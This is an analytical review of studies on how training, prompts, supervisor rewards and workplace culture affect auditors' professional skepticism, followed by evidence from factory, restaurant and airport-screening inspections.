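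*Enhancing auditors' professional skepticism through nudges* reports two experiments with blunter messages. A nudge is a small change to how a choice is presented, without removing any options. One nudge was a message telling young auditors that people their age are good at noticing aggressive reporting, which is accounting that overstates performance and breaks the rules. The other was a warning that regulators had recently punished auditors for missing such reporting, along with a request to imagine having to answer for their opinion.

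In an online experiment, 100 French auditors with up to a year's experience read 14 pieces of evidence about a company, 3 of which indicated aggressive reporting. They then rated the company's reporting overall from 1 (not aggressive) to 10 (very aggressive). The average rating was 6.43 without a nudge, 6.50 with the message about age, 6.20 with the warning and 7.19 with both. The researchers found that only the combination made a significant difference, but the overall test was not significant at the usual 5 percent level (p = 0.07). They conceded that a higher rating may not mean better skepticism. Most of the evidence did not indicate aggressive reporting, so it is hard to say whether 7.19 is a more accurate rating than 6.43.

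The researchers then brought 20 young auditors in Canada into a laboratory and tracked their eye movements. Each auditor examined 14 items for each of four companies and tried to pick out the aggressive ones. Without a nudge, they found an average of 0.93 of the 3 aggressive items (31%), and with a nudge they found 1.4 (47%).

Each company also had 11 sound items, so this experiment could have measured how well the auditors told aggressive items from sound ones. But the researchers counted only the hits, and the published counts fit either better checking or a lower threshold for picking items. Suppose the auditors had wrongly picked 1 of the 11 sound items before the nudges. If the nudges merely lowered their threshold by enough to produce the reported rise in hits, they would have picked about 2 afterwards, which is about two extra false alarms for each extra aggressive item caught. If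 they still picked only 1, the nudges improved their checking.

The warning may have led to more false alarms, because it mentioned punishment for missing aggressive items but none for wrongly objecting to sound ones. Practice may also explain some of the gain, because everyone first examined a company without a nudge. The eye-tracking data show that auditors looked at the items more often after a nudge and returned to them sooner. However, the main measure of attention was an average over all 14 items, so it does not show that auditors paid special attention to the suspicious ones.

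### University courses

A course allows more time than a prompt to teach people what misstatements look like. Carpenter, Durtschi and Gaynor (2011), in *The Incremental Benefits of a Forensic Accounting Course on Skepticism*, followed students who took a course on forensic accounting, which deals with investigating fraud. The students judged the risk of fraud on the first day, on the last day and again seven months later. The researchers compared their judgments with those of students who had taken the usual two auditing courses and those of a panel of fraud experts.

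The case included an unusually small bad debt expense, which is the cost a company records for customers it expects not to pay. Understating it makes profit look higher. After the course, students rated the risk higher than they had before it, and higher than the comparison group did. They then revised their ratings after reading a list of possible fraud risk factors. These ratings were also higher than before the course, and not significantly different from the experts'. Seven months later, the trained students still performed at the same level.

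This is the longest follow-up in any of these experiments, and the experts' ratings provide some standard of accuracy. Untrained students thought the individual risk factors were less relevant than the experts did, while trained students generally thought they were more relevant, so by that standard the course seems to have overcorrected.

Small exaggerations of this kind add up when there are several signs. Suppose that 2 percent of accounts are misstated and an auditor finds three independent red flags, each of which doubles the odds of misstatement. The probability rises to 14 percent. An auditor who treats each flag as tripling the odds would put it at 36 percent and might begin an expensive investigation. The students' overall ratings were close to the experts', so they did not show this error. They might show it on a sound account that happened to have several odd features, but the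 experiment did not include one.

The comparison group has a weakness too, because the students chose to take the forensic course, and people who choose to study fraud may differ from those who do not. Self-selection less easily explains the students' improvement between the first and last days, but familiarity with the task may account for part of it.

Kramer, Seda and Bobashev cite the experiment in *Current Opinions on Forensic Accounting Education* as evidence that forensic courses increase students' professional skepticism and that the effect lasts. That is a fair reading if a higher risk rating counts as skepticism, as Carpenter and colleagues assumed. The question matters in practice because such courses are now common. A 2014 count cited in the paper found 447 colleges and universities offering at least one.

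Ordinary auditing courses seem to do less. In *Can we teach professional scepticism?*, Healy, Murphy and colleagues surveyed two groups of postgraduate accounting students in Ireland before and after an auditing module in early 2021. Both groups had lectures, and one also worked through a video case about behavior and judgment. Thirty-nine students completed both surveys, and their scores on a skepticism questionnaire did not change in either group.

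A sample of 39 students is enough to detect a moderate average change, of about 0.45 standard deviations of the individual changes. If each group had about 20 students, the comparison between the two versions could reliably detect only a much larger effect of the video case, of roughly 0.9 standard deviations or more. So the study gives reasonable evidence that the module as a whole did not greatly change how students describe themselves, but very little evidence about the video.

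The Irish and American results are compatible because the studies measured different outcomes. The Irish study used a questionnaire about lasting traits, such as whether people like learning or are easy to persuade, and one module is unlikely to change the answers. The American students rated the risk in a particular set of accounts, which is closer to what a fraud course teaches. A student could learn to recognize a suspicious bad debt expense without becoming a more questioning person. Robinson's students did raise their Hurtt scores, but perhaps only because they had learned the expected answers.

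Healy and colleagues also compared the students with 392 auditors in Ireland. Trainees and seniors scored about the same as the students, while managers, directors and partners scored higher. In a follow-up, *Developing Professional Scepticism*, Healy, Murphy and colleagues found that 31 trainee accountants, who had worked for seven years on average, scored higher than 66 master's students. They concluded that experience develops skepticism, though skeptical people may simply be more likely to stay in the profession and be promoted.

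Higher scores among senior staff also do not mean that they check more skeptically. *Rank, Firm Culture* (2019) describes a study in which 166 auditors of different ranks worked on a typical audit task. Higher-ranking auditors were not consistently more skeptical in the information they looked for or in their judgments.

Comparing students by their formal education raises the same selection problem. In *Does accounting education affect professional skepticism and audit judgment?*, students in a professional accounting program scored higher than undergraduates on trait skepticism. The 227 participants, especially the less skeptical ones, still based their audit judgments mainly on their past experience with the client.

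*A Toolkit for Developing Professional Skepticism in the Accounting Classroom* (Agrawal, Birt and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent teaching method based on practice. Students search for planted misstatements in four cases on payroll, inventory, receivables and impairment, which is the loss a company records when an asset is worth less than its accounts show. Repeating the exercise across several cases is meant to make skeptical behavior a habit. Agrawal and colleagues report that the toolkit raised students' skepticism.

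Repeated practice on different kinds of account is a sensible way to help students apply a skill to new ones. But the toolkit has the same weakness that Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer saw in firms' own training, because students know there is something to find. Teachers could easily correct this by adding a few cases with nothing to find, without saying which they are, and could then count the false alarms.

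### Generating and eliminating explanations

Some researchers have tried to improve how auditors reason after noticing a red flag, rather than their attitude. Junior auditors often compare a company's figures with earlier years or with the rest of its industry, but they are worse than managers and partners at explaining unusual figures. In *Training auditors to perform analytical procedures using metacognitive skills*, Plumlee, Rixom and Rosman (2015) taught them to explain such figures in two steps, using metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking).

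In the first step, divergent thinking, the auditor lists as many explanations as possible without judging them. In the second, convergent thinking, the auditor removes those that do not work. The order matters because people who judge explanations as they go tend to settle on whatever came to mind first.

SF Magazine's *Improving Critical Thinking Skills* describes how the elimination works. For each explanation, the auditor asks two questions:

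- Is there anything unusual that the explanation leaves out?
- Does the explanation also account for things that are not unusual?

If either answer is yes, the auditor revises the explanation or looks for another. In the magazine's example, a company's customers are increasingly satisfied, but its sales are falling. A price cut might please customers and reduce revenue, but it would not explain why the company is also selling fewer units.

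The question about explaining too much needs more care. According to the magazine, easier credit could explain a rise in unpaid bills, but it would also explain growing sales. The explanation is therefore more likely if sales grew and less likely if they did not. An auditor who applied the question mechanically could reject a correct explanation because it fitted the rest of the accounts.

Plumlee and colleagues taught some junior auditors both divergent and convergent thinking, taught others only divergent thinking, and compared both groups with a control group. The auditors who learned only divergent thinking came up with more and better explanations than the control group. Those who learned both did better still and were more likely to think of the correct explanation and choose it.

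That result comes closer to showing better checking than a higher risk rating does, because the puzzle had a correct answer. It also suggests that auditors need to learn to discard possibilities as well as raise them. The training includes practice in discarding ideas, which most skepticism training leaves out. An auditor who can discard a bad explanation should also find it easier to drop a mistaken suspicion, though the experiment did not test that directly. Participants knew that the figures were unusual and needed explaining, whereas auditors at work first have to notice unusual figures, many of which turn out to be harmless.

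SF Magazine estimates that a basic training session would take about two hours, or four with practice and feedback. Many firms already hold annual training that could include it.

### What has lasted or carried over

Only the study of the forensic accounting course followed students for months. It shows that they can keep giving higher fraud risk ratings for at least seven months, although jobs or other courses may have reinforced the lesson for some of them. It does not show whether they would also have rated sound accounts as riskier. The experiments on prompts and on generating explanations measured accuracy better, but they do not show that the gains lasted for months.

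Evidence that training carries over to new kinds of work is weaker still. The forensic students learned about fraud and then judged fraud risk, and Plumlee and colleagues likewise tested their method for explaining unusual figures on the task it was designed for. SF Magazine argues that the method would suit financial professionals of all kinds. This is plausible because nothing in the method is specific to auditing, but the argument rests on how the method works, not on test results. None of the researchers trained auditors on one kind of misstatement and tested them months later on another.

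A prompt's effect may not need to last if the firm can repeat the prompt. If a reminder improves judgment for an afternoon, the firm could put one at the start of every task. But auditors might stop noticing it, as people do with most standing warnings. Testing whether repeated prompts keep working would require a trial that runs through many audits, and the prompt experiments covered only one or two tasks.

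A better test would not have to be very large. Researchers could train 40 auditors, leave another 40 untrained, and six months later give everyone 10 unfamiliar files, 5 of them sound. Each group would then make 200 decisions about sound files. That is about enough to detect a rise in false alarms from 10 to 20 percent, though somewhat too few if some auditors object much more readily than others. Peytcheva's experiment on the selection task had 163 participants, about twice as many as this test would use.

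## Experiments on rewards, supervisors and firm culture

An auditor who has learned to spot red flags still has to decide whether to follow them up, and the choice can affect the auditor's career. Auditors usually work for several supervisors a year. According to the working paper *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, firms combine the supervisors' ratings into a yearly score, rank staff with similar experience, and use the ranking to decide raises, bonuses and promotions. The main objective measure in these ratings is whether an auditor kept to the time budget, and following up a red flag usually takes extra hours.

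### The outcome effect

Suppose two junior auditors each find duplicate invoice numbers at a client and spend two extra days investigating them. One discovers fake sales and the other a software fault. They had the same information when they decided to investigate, so a supervisor who values good judgment should rate them equally.

Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, tested for the outcome effect, in which the result of an investigation affects how supervisors rate the work. They kept a staff member's judgments and actions the same and varied whether the investigation found a misstatement. Supervisors gave lower ratings when it did not, even though they acknowledged that the skepticism was appropriate.

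Staff who consulted their superiors during the investigation received better ratings, but consulting did not close the gap between investigations that found something and those that found nothing. Schaefer and Brazel, in *Research Insights—Auditor Professional Skepticism Part I*, add that the gap remained even when the evaluators had approved the extra work. A supervisor could therefore approve an investigation and later give someone a lower rating because it found nothing. Auditors in the field told the researchers that they expected the outcome to influence their superiors in this way.

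Brazel and three colleagues published a second study in 2019, with the subtitle "A Replication and a Failed Attempt at Mitigation". Between them, the two studies found that supervisors did not reward costly skepticism in any of these situations:

- The auditor had obtained the supervisor's approval first.
- The auditor had explained the extra hours in the budget file.
- The client's audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit, was likely to protect the team from the costs.

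The last result suggests that supervisors were reacting to more than budget overruns and annoyed clients, since protection from these did not improve the ratings. When the explanation turned out to be innocent, supervisors may have concluded that the staff member should have expected it.

The supervisors in these experiments rated fictional staff, but a similar bias appears in a real workplace. In *When and Why Do Supervisors' Evaluations Overweight Subordinates' Performance Outcomes?*, Ferguson (2025) compared coaches' ratings of professional football players after narrow wins and narrow losses. Luck often decides a close game, so the players should have performed about equally well on average in both. Coaches still gave much lower ratings after narrow losses, and player turnover tripled. The bias was stronger when the objective measures behind the coaches' subjective ratings were less complete.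 Auditing may be prone to the same problem because alertness is harder to measure than hours worked.

### Penalties and missing rewards

Suppose a supervisor gives 8 out of 10 to an auditor who investigates and finds a misstatement, and 6 to one who investigates and finds nothing. This gap alone does not show that the supervisor punishes unsuccessful skepticism, because that depends on the rating an auditor who never investigated would receive. If that rating is 7, investigating and finding nothing lowers the rating by one point. If it is 6, the supervisor is only rewarding success.

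Marshall, Mullis and colleagues ran two experiments with practicing auditors to separate these possibilities. They tested separately how the investigation, its result and the budget overrun affected supervisors' ratings. They found the same gap in ratings as the earlier researchers, but concluded that supervisors rewarded auditors who found a misstatement and did not penalize those who found none. Supervisors also did not penalize the unsuccessful auditors for going over budget.

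The distinction matters because most red flags have innocent explanations. Suppose a red flag has a 14 percent chance of pointing to a misstatement, and a supervisor adds 3 points to the auditor's rating for finding one and subtracts 1 point for finding nothing. Following up then lowers the rating by an average of 0.44 points (0.14 × 3 − 0.86 × 1 = −0.44). Even with a bonus three times the penalty, the auditor does better by ignoring the flag, unless someone is likely to discover the omission later. Without the penalty, following up raises the rating by an average of 0.42 points. At these odds, following up lowers the average rating whenever the penalty is greater than about one-sixth of the bonus.

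Marshall and colleagues' results are therefore reassuring about supervisors, but they may not change how staff behave. Junior auditors who believe that a fruitless investigation will count against them have a reason to avoid one, even if their supervisors would not mind.

### Getting supervisors to look past the result

One attempt to reduce the outcome effect has worked. *A Matter of Perspective* (Brown and Millar, 2023) tested whether supervisors would rate staff more fairly if they first imagined themselves in the staff member's position. According to the conference abstract, supervisors who did this gave higher ratings to an auditor whose appropriate skepticism had found no material misstatement. They were also about equally likely to rate the auditor "above expectations" whatever the investigation found.

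Asking supervisors to imagine the decision from the auditor's side may work because it reminds them that nobody knew the answer at the time. It may also make them more sympathetic in general. To separate these effects, researchers could have supervisors rate an auditor who wasted two days on a discrepancy that obviously did not matter. If the prompt raised that auditor's rating too, it would be making supervisors more lenient without helping them recognize good judgment.

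### A reward that backfired

An obvious remedy for the outcome effect is to reward justified skepticism whether or not the auditor finds anything. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer tested this during a training session with 112 audit seniors from one international accounting firm. The analysis covers 110 of them because two left out a necessary answer.

Each senior imagined working on a manufacturer's audit for the first time. Earlier in the audit, the senior had questioned changes in how long the company expected its equipment to last. The extra work found no misstatement, annoyed the client and put that part of the audit over budget. The manager then rated the senior's work. A randomly chosen half of the participants received "Exceeded Expectations", which served as the reward, and the others received "Met Expectations".

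Next, the seniors examined sales at the company's sporting goods division. Sales had grown by 9 percent, and the financial figures fitted that growth. However, nonfinancial measures such as the number of customer accounts and employees had fallen by 1 percent in the version with a minor red flag, 21 percent in the moderate version and 41 percent in the severe one. The seniors read in the case that more testing would probably exceed the budget and that managers would object to unnecessary tests. They then listed the issues they would raise with their manager and decided whether the sales figure needed more work.

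| Red flag | More work: no reward | More work: reward | Tell manager: no reward | Tell manager: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 35% | 45% | 31% | 44% |
| Moderate | 50% | 53% | 36% | 50% |
| Severe | 70% | 44% | 79% | 53% |

Overall, 47 percent of the rewarded seniors and 53 percent of the others called for more work, which is not a significant difference. But seniors without a reward were twice as likely to follow up a severe red flag as a minor one, while rewarded seniors followed up both about equally often.

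If a severe red flag deserves follow-up and a minor one does not, we can treat these percentages as hit and false alarm rates. Discrimination (d′) is then about 0.9 without the reward and about zero with it. The reward therefore seems to have made the seniors worse at choosing when to object, with little effect on how often they objected. This is only approximate, because nobody specified whether the sales figure was misstated, and a minor red flag may also be worth checking.

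Each combination of reward and red flag had only 16 to 20 seniors, so the percentages are imprecise. On a simple test, the difference between 70 and 44 percent could arise by chance about one time in nine. The evidence is stronger that the reward weakened the connection between seeing an inconsistency and acting on it. Both groups noticed that the severe red flag fitted the sales figures worse than the minor one. Among seniors without a reward, those who saw a larger inconsistency were more likely to call for more work (a correlation of 0.37). Among rewarded seniors the correlation was −0.06, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time.

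### Quitting while ahead

Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer think the rewarded seniors felt they had been lucky. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, holds that people who see themselves as ahead tend to avoid risks. A senior with an unexpectedly good rating has something to lose. Being skeptical again would risk another budget overrun with little chance of finding a misstatement, so the senior may think it safer not to.

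To test this explanation, the researchers asked the seniors how they would rank among their peers, from 1 to 10, if they consistently received the rating they had just read. The average answer was 8.65 with the reward and 4.90 without it. The seniors also rated how motivated they had been to be skeptical, which the reward barely changed. A statistical model then related both answers to the decision to call for more work:

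log odds of more work = 0.26 + 1.08 × reward − 0.34 × rank + 0.20 × motivation

In the formula, reward is 1 for rewarded seniors and 0 for the others, and log odds of zero mean a 50 percent chance. The formula gives a rewarded senior with average answers a 48 percent chance of calling for more work. If that senior expected the lower rank of 4.90, the chance would be 77 percent. The researchers estimated 75 percent using a related method. In this model, the reward encourages skepticism directly but discourages it by making seniors feel ahead, and the two effects nearly cancel out.

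The 75 percent figure is less certain than the experiment's direct results, because the researchers randomly assigned the reward but not the seniors' answers about rank. Someone who reads "Exceeded Expectations" will naturally expect a high rank, so the effect of the rating is hard to separate from the effect of the expected rank. The question was also about receiving such ratings consistently, whereas the theory is that seniors thought this rating was a lucky exception.

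Other answers fit the explanation better. Rewarded seniors expected their manager to rate their next piece of work lower than they thought it deserved. Unrewarded seniors expected a rating slightly higher than they thought the work deserved, although that difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.07).

The temptation to play safe had the strongest effect when the red flag was severe. The researchers had expected a severe flag to overcome it, because ignoring something so obvious is itself risky. The seniors thought that following up a severe flag was more likely to exceed the budget, which may explain why those with a good rating to protect held back. Budget worries are a less obvious reason for not telling the manager, which takes only a minute, but a manager who hears about a problem may ask the senior to investigate it.

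### Students and consistent rewards

The working paper contains only this experiment and a survey of supervisors. The published version, *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism? It Depends* (2022), reports three experiments, which Brazel's university, NC State, describes in a news release, *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors*. According to the release, rewarded auditors in the first experiment were less likely to act on red flags. In the working paper's data, this is clear only for severe red flags.

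In the second experiment, 36 professional auditors and 52 graduate accounting students worked through a similar case. The professionals responded like those in the first experiment, but students who received the reward were more likely to follow up on red flags. The students were not surprised to be rewarded for costly skepticism, and Brazel concluded that professionals learn at work not to expect such rewards.

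That is plausible, but students and auditors differ in many other ways, including how much they know about time budgets. The professional group also had only 36 people. If half of them received the reward and follow-up was again a yes-or-no decision, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a fall from 70 to 25 percent.

The third experiment involved 71 undergraduate and graduate students, half of whom read that their supervisor consistently supported costly skepticism. The increase in following up red flags was larger than before. According to the published abstract, consistent rewards made people less averse to risk and more skeptical. This supports the idea that rewards work when people can rely on them, but the participants had not yet learned to expect punishment. Auditors who have spent years under less supportive supervisors may take longer to believe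 a new one.

The 110 practicing audit seniors in the working paper were asked whether their own managers would reward skepticism that went over budget, strained relations with the client and found nothing. Among seniors who received no reward in the experiment, the third with the most supportive managers rated their motivation to be skeptical at 8.53 out of 10, compared with 6.83 for the rest. Seniors with supportive managers were also more likely to call for more work, after accounting for the other measures. A history of rewards for skepticism in general made no such difference.

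These results come from a survey question, so supportive managers may not be the cause. Skeptical seniors might seek out such managers or remember them more favorably. Seniors who had had supportive managers still played it safe after an unexpected reward.

If a supervisor consistently praises every investigation, staff may also start pursuing discrepancies that do not matter. Researchers who train language models with rewards can run into the same problem. All the students' cases in the third experiment contained a red flag, so it does not show whether a supportive supervisor would also have made them investigate ordinary accounts. A good reward scheme would have to reward doubt only when it was justified by what the auditor knew at the time. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer suggest documenting costly skepticism so that others can see it, although in the earlier studies an explanation in the budget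 file did not persuade supervisors to reward it.

### Which supervisors reward justified doubt

If consistent support helps, firms need supervisors who will provide it. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer surveyed 127 auditors from four firms, two of them Big Four. Nearly all had experience evaluating staff. Everyone read the same case, adapted from the 2016 study, in which a staff member noticed that a division's sales did not fit its nonfinancial measures. The staff member investigated, going over budget and annoying the client. The sales figure turned out to be correct, and the division had moved some operations overseas.

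On average, the supervisors thought the staff member had been slightly too skeptical, with a rating of 1.05 on a scale from −5 (not skeptical enough) through 0 (appropriate) to 5 (overly skeptical). Part of the outcome effect may therefore come from a real disagreement about how much checking a red flag deserves. But they all knew the investigation had found nothing, so hindsight may have influenced their ratings too.

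Supervisors in the working paper gave higher ratings if they expected their own audit partner to approve and if they had often consulted their superiors when exercising skepticism themselves. The ratings did not depend on overall Hurtt scores or on whether the supervisors' own managers had rewarded costly skepticism.

The later paper, *Who Rewards Appropriate Levels of Professional Skepticism?*, apparently uses the same survey but reaches a different conclusion about traits. According to its abstract, trait skepticism, especially suspending judgment, leads to better ratings. NC State's *How to Build a Team of 'Appropriately Skeptical' Financial Statement Auditors* reports that the researchers examined 19 variables and found three strong predictors: suspending judgment, working in a culture of consultation, and having received rewards for skepticism. The paper's abstract describes the third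 as a belief that the partner would view the skepticism favorably, which is closer to the working paper's finding.

People who suspend judgment would plausibly accept that an investigation can be right and still find nothing. But the link depends on how the researchers analyzed the data, and with 19 variables, one would probably appear significant by chance. The results on partners and consultation are more convincing because they appear in both versions. Even so, a supervisor who admires the staff member's work may assume that the partner would admire it too. A firm could test the partner's influence by telling randomly chosen supervisors that their partner supports costly skepticism and comparing their ratings with those of other supervisors.

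### What partners tell their teams

Partners also influence skepticism more directly through what they say before an audit. Carpenter and Reimers studied how audit managers responded when a partner placed high or low emphasis on skepticism, in cases with different levels of fraud indicators. IFAC reports that strong emphasis made managers more effective and efficient at identifying fraud risk factors and choosing relevant tests, which are only the first steps of an audit. If greater efficiency means that a larger share of the risks they listed were relevant, the emphasis improved the managers' accuracy as well as their effort.

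Harding and Trotman (2017), in *The effect of partner communications of fraud likelihood and skeptical orientation*, studied what a partner tells auditors about the likelihood of fraud and about whether to doubt the client's evidence or their own judgment. By Bayes' rule, auditors who are told that fraud is likely should worry more about any red flag, but this improves the audit only if the partner is right about the client. Advice to question their own judgment does not depend on the partner's guess, and could also help auditors drop a mistaken suspicion.

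One way to apply inward doubt is to repeat a risk assessment later in the audit. Brasel, Hatfield and colleagues (2019) found that auditors made more skeptical judgments when they did this, and also when they asked operational staff about fraud before starting detailed tests. Skeptical action increased somewhat, but only among auditors who were highly skeptical by nature. These results do not show whether the auditors became more accurate.

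Reminders can also have the opposite effect. Hammersley, Bamber and Carpenter (2010) reminded some auditors of the fraud risks that the team had identified during planning. When the file only summarized the risks, the reminder led auditors to rate fraud risk higher and ask for more evidence. When the file described the risks in detail, the reminder led them to rate fraud risk lower and ask for less evidence. The researchers concluded that the reminder and the detail together made the client's risks seem less typical of fraud. A partner who repeats a detailed list of risks may therefore make the team less alert to them.

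### Team discussions

Auditing standards require teams to hold a brainstorming session on how fraud might occur. Brazel, Carpenter and Jenkins (2010) surveyed auditors about these sessions on 179 real audits. They found some evidence that after better sessions, auditors' risk ratings matched the client's fraud risk factors more closely, and the amount of fraud-related testing matched those ratings more closely. These measures reflect how well auditors fit their response to the evidence, so a team that increased its testing everywhere would not necessarily do well on them. However, the auditors described their own sessions, and more careful teams may also have held better sessions, so the sessions themselves may not explain the results.

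The makeup of the group also seems to matter. McAllister, Blay and Kadous (2020) found that groups in which a minority of members had high trait skepticism thought of more possible frauds than groups with no such members, but groups with a skeptical majority did not. Less skeptical members tended to regard the lone skeptic as the best member of the group, and their own fraud risk ratings remained high after the discussion. A single skeptical auditor may therefore have a larger effect through colleagues than individual questionnaire studies suggest. But more ideas and higher risk ratings would help only if the additional ideas were good.

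Firms may have trouble keeping their most suspicious staff. In a survey that IFAC describes, auditors inclined toward presumptive doubt felt less suited to their jobs, trusted their organizations less and were more likely to want to leave. Auditors with neutral skepticism felt better suited to the work and were less likely to want to leave. These results may have more to do with distrust in general than with audit firms, because people who distrust others will often distrust their employers too.

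### Workload and what firms reward

Time pressure may limit skepticism even when supervisors support it. In the 2000s, US regulators shortened the deadline for companies' annual reports. Schaefer and Brazel report that the quality of companies' reported earnings fell when the change forced auditors to finish sooner. Partners who had experienced the new deadlines said in a survey that the added pressure may have limited their teams' skepticism. In another survey, auditors said they often worked past the point where quality began to suffer, and 40 percent said their judgment became impaired.

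The earnings data have an advantage over the experiments because they come from real audits that the deadline affected. However, they do not isolate skepticism. A rushed auditor may also make more arithmetic errors or have less time to correct known problems, and the companies' own accountants also had less time.

Auditors in a survey by Westermann and colleagues, which Schaefer and Brazel summarize, thought that inspections and reviews of their work made them more skeptical, while time budgets and excessive documentation made them less so. Inspections can therefore also reduce skepticism if they lead firms to demand more paperwork, which leaves auditors less time to investigate something odd.

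What firms emphasize in appraisals may also matter. *Performance Evaluations in Audit Firms* links client-focused appraisals to dysfunctional behavior, which in audit research includes shortcuts such as signing off on unfinished tests. A focus on audit quality seemed to limit such behavior. Fewer shortcuts would probably help auditors both detect faults and clear innocent discrepancies, because both require finishing the test.

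### Learning culture

Evidence on a firm's wider culture is more tentative. In an unfinished 2019 draft, *Do Higher-Ranking Auditors Behave More Skeptically?*, Grohnert, Meuwissen and colleagues studied whether auditors learn more from experience in firms where people can admit mistakes, ask why and challenge one another's judgments. The draft is about the 166 auditors whose skepticism did not consistently rise with rank.

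The auditors worked on a case about accounts receivable while a computer recorded which information they opened. They then filled in a questionnaire about the learning culture where they worked. Those who reported a supportive culture searched for information more skeptically and intended to take more skeptical action. The difference appeared mainly among managers and partners, which fits the idea that culture affects people gradually.

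The study recorded what auditors opened, which is better than asking them how carefully they searched. But the researchers did not assign anyone to a culture, and they measured culture through each auditor's own impressions, which can vary widely within one firm. Managers who enjoy their work may both search more thoroughly and describe the same workplace more favorably than their colleagues.

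## Evidence from inspectors, screeners and investigators

Audit researchers seldom know which accounts were misstated, so they can rarely count an auditor's hits and false alarms. Psychologists can count them when they put a gun in an X-ray image or ask a volunteer to lie, because they then know the right answer. Researchers who study factory and restaurant inspectors lack that certainty, but inspectors visit thousands of similar sites, many of them repeatedly, so the researchers can compare several reports on the same place.

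### Factory audits

Many companies that sell clothes, toys or electronics hire auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories follow a code of conduct covering issues such as child labor, pay and fire safety. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors worked through a list of yes-or-no items, such as locked exits or missing first-aid supplies, and reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

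Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory and adjusted for the number of earlier audits, because factories tend to fix the problems that auditors report. The table shows the average differences they found.

| Difference between audits | Change in violations reported |
|---|---|
| Best-trained team member had taken one more course | +0.14 |
| A team member had audited the factory before | −0.3 |
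| Factory or its agent paid for the audit, not the buyer | −0.6 |
| All-female team instead of all-male | +0.35 |
| Mixed team instead of all-male | almost +0.5 |

The courses taught auditors skills such as interpreting labor laws and detecting manipulated payroll records. Taking seven more courses was associated with finding about one more violation. A graduate degree made no significant difference, and neither did training in a particular buyer's program or a certifier's rules. Learning how to find violations therefore seems to have mattered more than general education or learning what a client wanted.

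More experienced teams also reported more violations, though each additional year made less difference. The fitted curve implies that a team whose longest-serving member had five years at the company would report roughly 20 percent more violations than one whose longest-serving member had one year. The curve levels off at around nine years.

More reported violations could mean better detection or a greater readiness to report. The payroll training plausibly improved auditors' ability to tell false records from genuine ones, because even a suspicious auditor will struggle to recognize a false record without knowing how factories falsify them. Who pays for the audit should not affect an auditor's ability to spot violations, so the lower counts when factories paid probably reflect less effort or a higher threshold for reporting. The data cannot confirm either interpretation, since nobody knows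 how many violations each factory had. High counts are also not always a sign of skill. Research on government inspectors cited by Short and colleagues suggests that newcomers sometimes report everything because they lack the confidence to judge which violations matter.

Occasionally an accident reveals faults that inspectors missed. In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows. Auditors had certified the factory only weeks earlier under a standard that forbids both. But disasters, like company collapses in financial auditing, don't reveal when checkers have reported faults that didn't exist.

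The study was observational, so it does not prove that the courses caused the extra findings. The auditing company said it assigned people by language, availability and the need for a qualified team leader, which makes it less likely that it deliberately sent the best-trained auditors to the worst factories. The researchers obtained similar results when they used the average training and experience of auditors at the local office, which does not depend on who visited a particular factory. Auditors who take many courses may still be more diligent to begin with. Short and colleagues call for randomized field experiments, which could show whether the training itself increases findings.

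### Restaurant inspections

The same inspector can also be stricter on one occasion than on another. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, analyzed 12,017 food-safety inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska, Lake County in Illinois and Camden County in New Jersey. They compared each inspector's visits to the same establishment on different dates and found that the inspector's schedule affected the results:

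- Inspectors cited about 3 percent fewer violations for each inspection they had already completed that day.
- They cited 5 percent fewer when the visit looked likely to run past their usual finishing time.
- They cited 1.5 percent more for each violation they had found at the previous establishment.
- They cited 8 percent more if the previous establishment had become noticeably worse since its last inspection, but a noticeable improvement there had no significant effect.

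An inspector would cite about 9 percent fewer violations at the fourth inspection of the day than at the first. Ibanez and Toffel attribute this to fatigue. An inspector has to move around the kitchen, recall the rules and sometimes argue with the owner, all of which get harder as the day goes on.

The establishments that inspectors visited later in the day had slightly more violations on their previous record, so the pattern probably didn't come from leaving the cleaner restaurants until last. It could also arise if kitchens became cleaner during the day, but the inspectors thought they were more likely to become dirtier. Although nobody randomized the schedules, these checks make it fairly convincing that timing affected the findings.

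It is harder to say what changed in the inspectors, because the number of citations can fall for different reasons. An inspector who is too tired to check the walk-in freezer has less evidence, which lowers discrimination, while one who sees a violation but lets it pass to avoid an argument has raised the threshold.

Ibanez and Toffel assume that inspectors miss violations but never invent them, because a citation requires evidence. If so, every additional citation makes an inspection more accurate. The assumption is reasonable for a refrigerator at the wrong temperature, but less so for items that call for judgment. Inspectors confirmed it in interviews, but they may not be the best judges of whether their own citations are false. The IAASB makes a similar assumption about final audit opinions.

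The influence of the previous restaurant is hard to justify as a response to evidence, because a dirty kitchen at one restaurant gives an inspector almost no information about the next. The influence could still improve results by making a lax inspector look harder.

The published version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, estimates that inspectors would detect 11 percent more violations if the schedule effects disappeared and the effects of the previous inspection doubled. Ibanez and Toffel give this as a rise from 2.42 to 2.69 violations per inspection in *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*. The full gain is unrealistic because managers cannot arrange for every inspection to follow a bad one, but they could limit the number of inspections per day. The 2017 draft estimates that citations would rise by 3.1 percent without the effect of earlier inspections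 and by 1.4 percent without the effect of the approaching end of the shift.

The supplement also converts the 11 percent into a 44 percent fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness. That figure depends on a study of Los Angeles restaurants that had to display their hygiene grades. The fear of losing customers may have improved those kitchens much more than a few extra citations would. Ibanez and Toffel call their estimates illustrative and acknowledge that the conversion may exaggerate the benefits.

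### Rare weapons at airport checkpoints

Airport screeners examine X-ray images of bags, nearly all of them harmless. In a laboratory version of the task, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 in 100 did. Psychologists call this rise in missed targets the prevalence effect.

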